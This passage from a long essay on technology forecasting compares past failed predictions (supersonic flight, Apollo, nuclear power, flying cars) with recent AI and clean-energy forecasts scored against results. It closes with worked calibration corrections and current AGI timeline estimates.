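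*U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) illustrates the benefits of repealing the ban with a three-hour flight from New York to London. Nearly all of that route is over the sea, where the ban never applied, and Concorde flew it for about 25 years in about three and a half hours.

### The space budget after Apollo

Some writers attribute all these cases to a single change in attitude. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) groups the end of the Moon landings with the retreat from supersonic travel and nuclear power, and compares them to Ming China's decision to give up its great fleets.

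US spending on space began to fall too early for a cultural backlash to explain it well. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing and four years before the first Earth Day, and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975. After inflation, the agency's budget fell by nearly two-thirds between 1966 and 1974. Congress had paid for Apollo mainly to beat the Soviet Union, and once victory looked likely, it gave priority to the Vietnam War and new social programmes.

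Energy did not limit the Moon landings either. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings because it lacked a reason to go that Congress would pay for. It could easily have bought the fuel, and it already had the rockets, two of which ended up complete in museums.

### What travellers would pay for

Private customers made similar judgements. A supersonic flight across the Atlantic saved about three and a half hours. If a seat cost $3,000 more each way than one on a slower aircraft, it was worth buying only for someone who valued an hour at more than $850. Most passengers preferred cheaper seats, and airlines provided them. The number of air passengers worldwide rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, although aircraft flew no faster. Flying uses a great deal of energy per passenger, so this growth is another problem for Hall's thesis.

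Flying cars would have had to compete with both airliners and ordinary cars. Hall cites research showing that people in very different societies all travel for about an hour a day. He takes this as an argument for speed, since a vehicle that goes twice as far in the hour puts four times as much land within reach. But Smith estimates that a flying car beats the alternatives only on trips of about 150 to 500 miles, which would take one to three hours each way. Few people want to commute that far, and most already have shops and restaurants nearby. The research Hall cites supports Smith, because a return trip of that length would take at least the travel time people usually spend in two days.

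Safety and noise further reduce the market for flying cars. Seliger suggests in a review, also called *Where Is My Flying Car?*, that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. McCluskey thinks flying cars should have become about as common as motorcycles, and he considers lawsuits the industry's biggest problem.

American makers of small aircraft suffered badly from lawsuits. They delivered about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Congress then protected them from most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Production recovered somewhat but never reached a quarter of the 1978 figure. Liability was therefore part of the cause of the decline. It could have been the whole cause, because the market might not have recovered from a 16-year slump even after the law changed.

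### Cases that separate the explanations

Most of the failed technologies were energy-intensive, but they were also large, dangerous, noisy and expensive, and many needed a government's money or permission. Their failure is therefore consistent with every explanation. Technologies that had only some of these features are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

Solar power produces energy on a large scale, yet it became cheap in the decades when Hall thinks society had turned against energy. Official and academic forecasters underestimated how fast its cost would fall. Rupert Way, Doyne Farmer and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in about 2,900 projections from the main energy models, the cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020. The fall was below 6 per cent a year in all of them. The actual rate was 15 per cent, so costs fell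 by about 80 per cent over the decade instead of the 23 per cent implied by the average projection. Similarly, a committee of the US National Research Council expected the price of lithium-ion packs for cars to fall by about 35 per cent by 2020, but it fell by almost 90 per cent.

These forecasters underrated energy technology, the opposite of the mid-century mistake. Small, mass-produced units are a good explanation for the fall in costs, and generous subsidies in Germany and later China gave manufacturers practice in making them. Hall could reply that environmentalists liked solar panels and so didn't oppose them. That defends his point about regulation but not his view, which Smith quotes, that renewable energy can't supply what civilisation needs at an affordable price.

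Nuclear construction costs followed different paths in countries whose governments were friendlier to the industry. France built most of its reactors through one state-owned utility, using a few standard designs, and gave opponents little chance to obstruct them. Building costs still rose, though much less than in the United States. France's recent reactor at Flamanville took 17 years and cost about four times its original budget. McCluskey finds that costs in South Korea kept falling as one state company repeated similar designs. The Korean figures may make the industry look slightly better than it was, since investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

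Smith also notes that electricity costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour in France and 18 in the United States. This is weak evidence about reactor costs, because household prices include taxes and grid costs, and America has cheap gas. Evidence from China is mixed. Smith reports that reactors there cost no less to build than in 2010. McCluskey, who owns shares in a Chinese nuclear company, calculates that the price of the company's electricity fell by nearly 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018. Both can be right, since the price of electricity depends on more than construction costs.

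Human hibernation, one of the worst failures on Kahn and Wiener's list, is the clearest case against energy as a general explanation for the failed forecasts. Biologists didn't know how to make people hibernate. A hibernating person would use less energy than one who was awake, hibernation needs no large machines, and no protest movement stopped it.

| Case | Explanation it supports | Explanation it weakens |
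|---|---|---|
| Computers | Distance from physical limits; parts that improve by shrinking; low energy use | None of them |
| American reactors | Regulation; large, complicated units; slower demand | Physical limits |
| French reactors | Large, complicated units | Public hostility as the whole cause |
| South Korean reactors | Regulation and management | Large units as a bar to falling costs |
| Supersonic airliners | Drag and noise; weak demand | The 1973 ban as the main cause |
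| Lunar bases | Government budgets | Energy supply; regulation |
| Small private aircraft | Lawsuits; weak demand | Physical limits |
| Ordinary air travel | Demand for low fares | Energy intensity |
| Solar panels and batteries | Small units; subsidies | A general stagnation in energy technology |
| Human hibernation | Missing knowledge | Energy; regulation; unit size |

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. South Korea shows that reactors don't have to get more expensive, and hibernation shows that a forecast can fail even when the technology wouldn't use much energy. But ten cases can't show how much each cause contributed. Writers on the subject picked most of them because they were striking, and several are related, such as the French and South Korean reactors, which both descend from American designs. The entries in the table are also judgements, and a reader who thinks the threat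 of a ban scared off Concorde's buyers would fill in that row differently.

A fairer test would start with a complete list of forecasts, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred. One group of judges would rate each forecast technology for energy use, unit size, danger and dependence on public money, without considering whether it arrived. A second group would score the outcomes. Even then, a hundred items might be too few to separate causes that often occur together.

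The new American rule on supersonic flight may provide more evidence. If airlines buy many supersonic jets for overland routes after the ban ends, regulation mattered more than the history of Concorde suggests. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because the noise limit may hold those jets to a speed that saves passengers little more than an hour between New York and Los Angeles.

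## Recent forecasts of AI and clean energy scored against results

Scoring recent forecasting tournaments and surveys takes much less guesswork than scoring mid-century forecasts, because forecasters give probabilities on fixed questions with closing dates. Readers can therefore check the forecasters' calibration as well as their hit rate. Since 2022, forecasters have answered such questions about both AI and clean energy, which allows a small test of whether people still underrate computing and overrate energy.

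### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and experts in fields such as AI and climate change. They forecast answers to 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

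Three of the AI questions were about standard tests. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

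| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasts of clean energy, unlike those of AI, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in all six cases, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

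Physics explains part of the hydrogen error. Splitting water takes at least 39 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen, and commercial equipment uses about 55, so efficiency can improve by a factor of at most about 1.4. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs $2.75 per kilogram. The experts' forecast left 75 cents for equipment, staff and loan interest, and interest rates rose sharply soon after the tournament began.

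The forecasts for carbon capture may have been wrong because of a single project. Occidental Petroleum planned to open a plant in Texas in 2024 that could capture up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but it did not open that year. Two disappointing technologies also don't represent clean energy as a whole, since forecasters in the 2010s badly underestimated how fast solar panels and batteries would get cheaper.

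No single AI result in the table proves much, since events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to 1 in 500. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so a forecaster who thought that improvement unlikely would have been wrong four times for one reason. If the results were completely dependent on each other, the chance of all four could be no higher than the smallest single probability, 2.3 per cent for superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for experts. On either assumption, the superforecasters look too pessimistic about AI, while the evidence that the experts were too pessimistic is weaker.

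Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they asked about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Predicting no change works very well for the use of nuclear weapons but very badly for a test on which scores are climbing, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

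### The AI Digest survey

People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Around the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 did. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the answers, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

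| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
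| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. In December 2024, while some people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to about 25 per cent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 per cent too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 per cent too high. These errors offset each other when the forecasts were combined.

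Among the tests, the respondents were furthest off on Cybench, which measures hacking ability. Their forecasts were too low because some did not extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The respondents also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high". They doubted that a model could give much useful help to people with only basic training, but OpenAI did raise the rating.

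Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was running at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40 per cent of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a single year, faster than even this enthusiastic group expected.

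About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, an average of 81 per cent of these ranges did contain it, which is good calibration and far better than Kahn and Wiener's. The figure was 58 per cent for revenue and 73 per cent for public concern. But the same unexpected result affected all 111 revenue ranges, so they amount to a single trial. Results from a different year might have reversed the contrast with the tests.

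The survey partly matches what Wise and Arb Research found in much older predictions, that forecasters predict a technology more accurately than its effects on society. But respondents erred in both directions, overestimating how much people would worry about AI and greatly underestimating how much they would pay for it.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts from industry, universities and policy organisations every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One of its questions concerns a measure devised by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

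METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve of how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work.

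When the panel began a survey on 20 April 2026, the best AI model had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take people 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated it at 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was within 18 minutes of the experts' and 24 minutes of the superforecasters', with more than seven months left in the year. Companies have released stronger models since then, so those two forecasts are almost certainly too low as well.

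The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster doubling time of four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April would have grown to about 6 hours by the end of December. Both trends were reasonable to extrapolate, so the experts could have followed the slower one and still forecast far less than the faster one implied.

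The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had the same difficulty. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by December, at the easier standard of 50 per cent success. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent progress seemed faster. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released ten weeks earlier. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative, although the uncertainty around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

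It is hard to say how far the panel will miss by, because the models now exceed the range that METR's tasks can measure well. METR warned in May that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the final score may depend on which set of tasks is used.

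Even the older figures depend on choices about how to time people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but hardly changes the doubling time. If that increase holds at the 80 per cent standard, it would lift Mythos Preview to about 4 hours and settle the panel's question without any new model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

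A forecast can also be too low for a test and too high for the real work the test is supposed to represent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts scores on other tests into METR's units and gets 26.7 hours for 1 September, nearly eight times the experts' forecast. This figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and Naam presents it as misleading. Naam puts the corresponding figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google at about 12 and 9 minutes. METR's new tasks suggest that models are similarly weak where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

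The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the hardest set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, compared with the two or so that the experts expected for 2026.

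The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem, and mathematicians had solved only one of the original seven. The experts' median estimate was 60 per cent. A quarter of them gave more than 81 per cent, and another quarter gave less than 30 per cent.

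An OpenAI model settled the panel's question in September 2026 by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. According to Scientific American, this is the second Millennium problem ever solved. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Quanta Magazine traces some of the groundwork to earlier human results, including one from 2013 about fluid spinning in a cylinder. The continuing dispute over credit doesn't affect the score, because the panel's question counted substantial help as well as an independent solution.

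It would be unfair to call a forecast of 60 per cent wrong, since it rated the outcome more likely than not. The date is much more surprising than the event. At a constant annual rate, a 60 per cent chance over fifteen years is about 6 per cent a year. Most experts presumably thought the chance would rise as AI improved, which would put the chance of an answer in 2026 below that.

### Questions that resolve early

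The panel's results look worse than they should because underestimates of AI progress can be scored sooner than overestimates. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve as "no" until 2040. Similarly, a model can beat the forecast for a record test score months before the deadline, but a shortfall can't be confirmed until the deadline. The questions resolved in the panel's first year and a half will therefore mostly be those where AI moved faster than expected, even if the panel is well calibrated overall. Its cautious-looking forecasts of AI at work, such as help with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, have not been scored yet.

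The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey largely avoid this bias, because most of their questions had fixed dates and were scored whatever the outcome. Their weakness is that they cover few independent subjects. The four AI results in the tournament, most of the AI Digest tests and the panel's three questions all depend on the same progress in language models between 2022 and 2026. Hydrogen and carbon capture add perhaps two more independent cases, or fewer if the same rise in interest rates hurt both. The energy forecasts of the 1970s had the same weakness.

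The recent forecasts are few, but they show fairly clearly that well-informed people, giving probabilities under good conditions, still underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The difference between the 2022 superforecasters and the AI Digest respondents suggests that forecasters can avoid this mistake over short periods, though the AI Digest respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen ChatGPT.

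### Driverless cars

Forecasts about AI have also been far too optimistic. Between 2012 and 2018, companies building driverless cars, a transport technology whose main difficulty is computing, made confident predictions.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | 2020, in Phoenix |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
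| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in large-scale taxi service | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides are driverless | 2021 | Not met by late 2026 |
| Waymo, 2018: 20,000 new cars could serve a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 51,000 a day in California in September 2026 |

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs a commercial robotaxi service. The service was open to the public in 14 cities in September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and expanded further in October (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, it provided 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50 per cent more than a year before (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

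Brin's forecast of capability was reasonably close, off by about three years. The forecasts of deployment were much worse. Even if riders in other states took twice as many trips as Californians, Waymo's total would be about 150,000 a day, less than a sixth of the million it had thought possible several years earlier. At 50 per cent growth a year, California alone would need about seven more years to reach a million trips a day. Cost is also still a problem, since Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars drove 48 per cent of their miles in California between July and September without a passenger.

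The delay is probably due to the standard of reliability that driverless taxis must meet. Energy and physical limits can't explain it, because a driverless taxi needs little more energy than an ordinary one. A programmer who checks a model's work can find it very useful even if it succeeds on only 80 per cent of software tasks, but a car that handles 80 per cent of journeys safely can't go on the road. Engineers had to deal with rare events one after another, while regulators and the public watched for accidents. RAND's experts made a similar mistake in 1964 about machines that would translate, teach and manage.

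These predictions are a poor sample of opinion. They came from executives with cars, shares or a service to sell, who gave no probabilities, and people remember the predictions because they failed. Sceptics also attached dates to their forecasts. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a large American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo offered such a service in Phoenix by 2020. Brooks could object that people still help the cars remotely, and Hubbard counts about four such interventions per hundred rides in California, but nobody is at the wheel.

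## Calibrating AI timelines with the historical record

The driverless-car forecasts were about three years too early on capability and much more than that on deployment, so no single adjustment would have corrected both. Broader AI forecasts have the same problem. A prediction that AI will transform the economy by 2040 contains at least four predictions: that AI systems will be able to do the work, that they will do it cheaply enough, that people will use them widely, and that the results will reach the physical world of houses, hospitals and power stations. Forecasters have made different mistakes about each, so each needs its own reference class.

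### Splitting a forecast into parts

Forecasts of AI capability should be split by target, because recent forecasters mostly underestimated AI's performance on particular tests, while forecasters from Simon onwards expected general intelligence decades too early. Planners overestimated the price of computing and underestimated the price of reactors, and AI prices have so far followed the same pattern as computing. Wide use tended to come later than forecasters expected, as with the Picturephone, office automation and robotaxis. Predicted physical effects often never happened. For example, Ware thought that faster computers would lead to control of the weather, but they only improved weather forecasts.

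The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines AGI only by capability and cost. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which excludes jobs such as plumbing. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that cost four times as much as an accountant would meet the cost limit, though few firms would replace their accountants with it.

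Confidence should also fall as a forecast makes more claims. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80 per cent chance of being able to do most office work by 2040, a 90 per cent chance of being cheap enough if it is able, a 60 per cent chance of wide use if it is both able and cheap enough, and a 50 per cent chance of greatly speeding up construction if all of that happens. Multiplying these gives the whole forecast a chance of about 22 per cent, although no single step seemed unlikely. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A forecaster who forgets this will usually get too low a combined estimate, because a capable and cheap technology is easier to sell.

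### A worked correction

The same panel's forecast of AI's impact by 2040 can show how to apply a past hit rate. In spring 2026 the panel rated that impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of level 8, 24 per cent of level 9 and 11 per cent of level 10, which adds up to a 70 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

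Kahn and Wiener held their hundred predictions at about 90 per cent confidence, on Muehlhauser's reading, and about 45 per cent came true. Subtracting 45 points from every forecast would not work, because a 30 per cent forecast would become negative. Converting probabilities to odds avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

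A probability of 90 per cent means odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. A hit rate of 45 per cent means odds of 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. Kahn and Wiener's odds were therefore too high by a factor of 9 ÷ 0.82, or about 11.

The panel's 70 per cent means odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. Dividing by 11 gives odds of 0.21. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability of 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 17.5 per cent.

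Kahn and Wiener's hit rate for computing and communication was 80 per cent, or odds of 4. Their forecast odds of 9 were therefore only 2.25 times too high. Dividing odds of 2.33 (a probability of 70 per cent) by 2.25 gives 1.04, or a probability of about 51 per cent. Statisticians call this a shift in log-odds, because dividing odds by a fixed number subtracts a fixed amount from their logarithm.

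So the same forecast becomes 17.5 or 51 per cent depending on the reference class. The result also depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were, which nobody knows exactly. The table shows how a 70 per cent forecast changes if their real confidence was lower or higher. The 75 per cent figure is near the middle of the range implied by the milder reading of their words.

| Kahn and Wiener's assumed confidence | Corrected by the whole list | Corrected by computing |
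|---|---|---|
| 75% | 39% | 76% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 51% |
| 95% | 9% | 33% |

On the mildest reading, the forecasters were slightly underconfident about computers, so the computing correction raises the forecast. Scoring a few forecasts more strictly could lower the computing hit rate to 60 per cent, which would reduce the corrected forecast from 51 to 28 per cent.

Using a shift is an assumption. All hundred predictions had roughly the same stated confidence, so we can't tell from the list how often Kahn and Wiener would have been right about claims they gave a 70 or 30 per cent chance. If their confidence carried no information, the best estimate for any prediction of this kind would be 45 per cent, however sure the forecaster felt.

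The correction also works only for claims that something will arrive. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure that AI will match electricity by 2040 is 30 per cent sure that it won't. Dividing the odds of "won't" by 11 would cut the chance of failure to 4 per cent and raise the original forecast to 96 per cent, which is absurd. Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to see, so their list provides no evidence about predictions that something won't happen.

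Neither version quite suits the panel's forecast, which is about AI's effect on society. Mid-century novelists were right about 51 per cent of the time on what technology could do, but only 35 per cent of the time on how it would interact with the economy and culture. Their odds of being right were 1.9 times as high on the first question as on the second. If the same ratio holds today, someone who is 70 per cent sure that AI will be capable enough should be about 55 per cent sure of the social result, before any correction for overconfidence.

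The strongest objection to correcting present forecasts this way is that present forecasters may not overestimate as Kahn and Wiener did. The whole-list correction would have cut the panel's 60 per cent forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem to 12 per cent, and the computing correction would have cut it to 40 per cent, yet the event happened within about a year. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI were also too low.

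Correcting for past forecasting errors can lead to new ones. Luu describes how the physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier forecasters had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop. O'Neill overcorrected, predicting in 1981 that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with more under construction every year. The earlier underestimates dated from before the Moon race, and by 1981 governments had stopped spending on spaceflight at the scale of that race.

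### Which class AI belongs to

There are good reasons to treat AI as computation. It runs on chips, copying a program costs almost nothing, and the price of a given test score has fallen faster than the price of computing ever did. Forecasters have also kept underestimating it. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Before the survey closed, METR's figure for the best model was already 3.1 hours. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or five to ten months at a doubling time of four to seven months. The median expert's forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown.

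Mid-century forecasters predicted computing power well but were poor at predicting what it would achieve. A forecaster today can therefore reasonably use the computing record to predict prices, speeds and perhaps test scores, but it gives much less support to a claim that AI will be able to run a company.

AI is also a heavy industry that needs power stations, chip factories and very large buildings. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. That growth of about 15 per cent a year is fast for electricity but slow for AI. A company that drew one gigawatt and doubled its use every year would need 1,024 gigawatts after ten years, about twice the average output of all American power stations. Like Starr's electricity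 trend, that growth has to end, but we can't tell when from this calculation.

Voters may end it sooner in some places. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and voted against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

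These votes are evidence of resistance, but it is less widespread than they suggest. A measure reaches the ballot only where people care enough to put it there, and a company that loses a vote in one town can try another town or country. The nuclear industry's history suggests that delay is the larger risk, since it helped make American reactors so expensive.

A power shortage would limit how much computing AI companies can do, but better programs could keep improving AI for a while by getting more out of the same chips. How long that could last is one of the main disagreements among current forecasters.

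The third class consists of predictions of human-level machine intelligence, which people since the 1950s have expected in about twenty years. The class contains only failures because the first success would end it, so its record alone is a weak reason to ignore any date. Several narrower goals did arrive, but later than forecast. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a computer chess champion, and it took 39, or 3.9 times as long. Gordon and Helmer's panel allowed 26 years for a machine to get a high IQ score, and it took about 61, or 2.3 times as long. Dostert expected useful machine translation within five years, and it took about 55.

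Applying these ratios to a forecast of AGI in four years gives 2036 if the wait is multiplied by 2.3, 2042 if by 3.9 and 2070 if by 11. The ratios come from three cases, all famous for being late, and leave out goals that AI reached ahead of most forecasts, such as Olympiad mathematics. They do show that a goal can be decades late without being impossible.

A forecaster can combine reference classes. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to behave like Kahn and Wiener's computing entries or like their whole list can average the two corrected figures, 51 and 17.5 per cent, to get about 34 per cent. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but writing them down lets the forecaster revise them when evidence arrives.

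### What forecasters expect now

The panel's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gives an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI is eventually achieved, which they give about an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by then is only about 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as if one person had given them all. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before an AI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

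That result and others like it changed the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that the kind of mathematics AI does well is close to what AI research needs. AI systems are good at well-defined problems with checkable answers and at persistently combining ideas from distant fields. These skills leave out much of what matters in mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. But an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and it can measure that without a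 new theory.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, was already known. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have combined the parts two years earlier, and machines that kept trying combinations might have found the design then.

One weakness of the comparison is that checking a proof by computer takes little computing power, whereas testing a new way to train a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An AI company with a million good ideas might still be able to test only a few of them. Patel's claim is also narrower than it may sound. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work all day and had seen no sign of what Patel describes. Patel agreed that current models lack basic abilities to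 learn, which limits their productivity, and called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

Patel changed forecast dates by several years in three months. The Atomic Energy Commission also raised its forecasts year after year as reactor orders came in, and each revision made them less accurate. But forecasters who didn't respond to recent progress in AI have done badly since 2022. Whether a quick revision is justified depends on how directly the evidence behind it bears on the prediction. Mathematical proofs bear much more directly on AI research than on running a hospital, for example.

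Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is ten years earlier than the panel's date for AGI, even though full automation presumably includes physical work and is therefore a harder standard. Few people who follow AI closely would have called 2040 a cautious date a decade ago.

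Erdil disagrees with those who expect superintelligence sooner mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data find ways to use them better, and the improved systems find further improvements, until ten years of progress happen in perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50 per cent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

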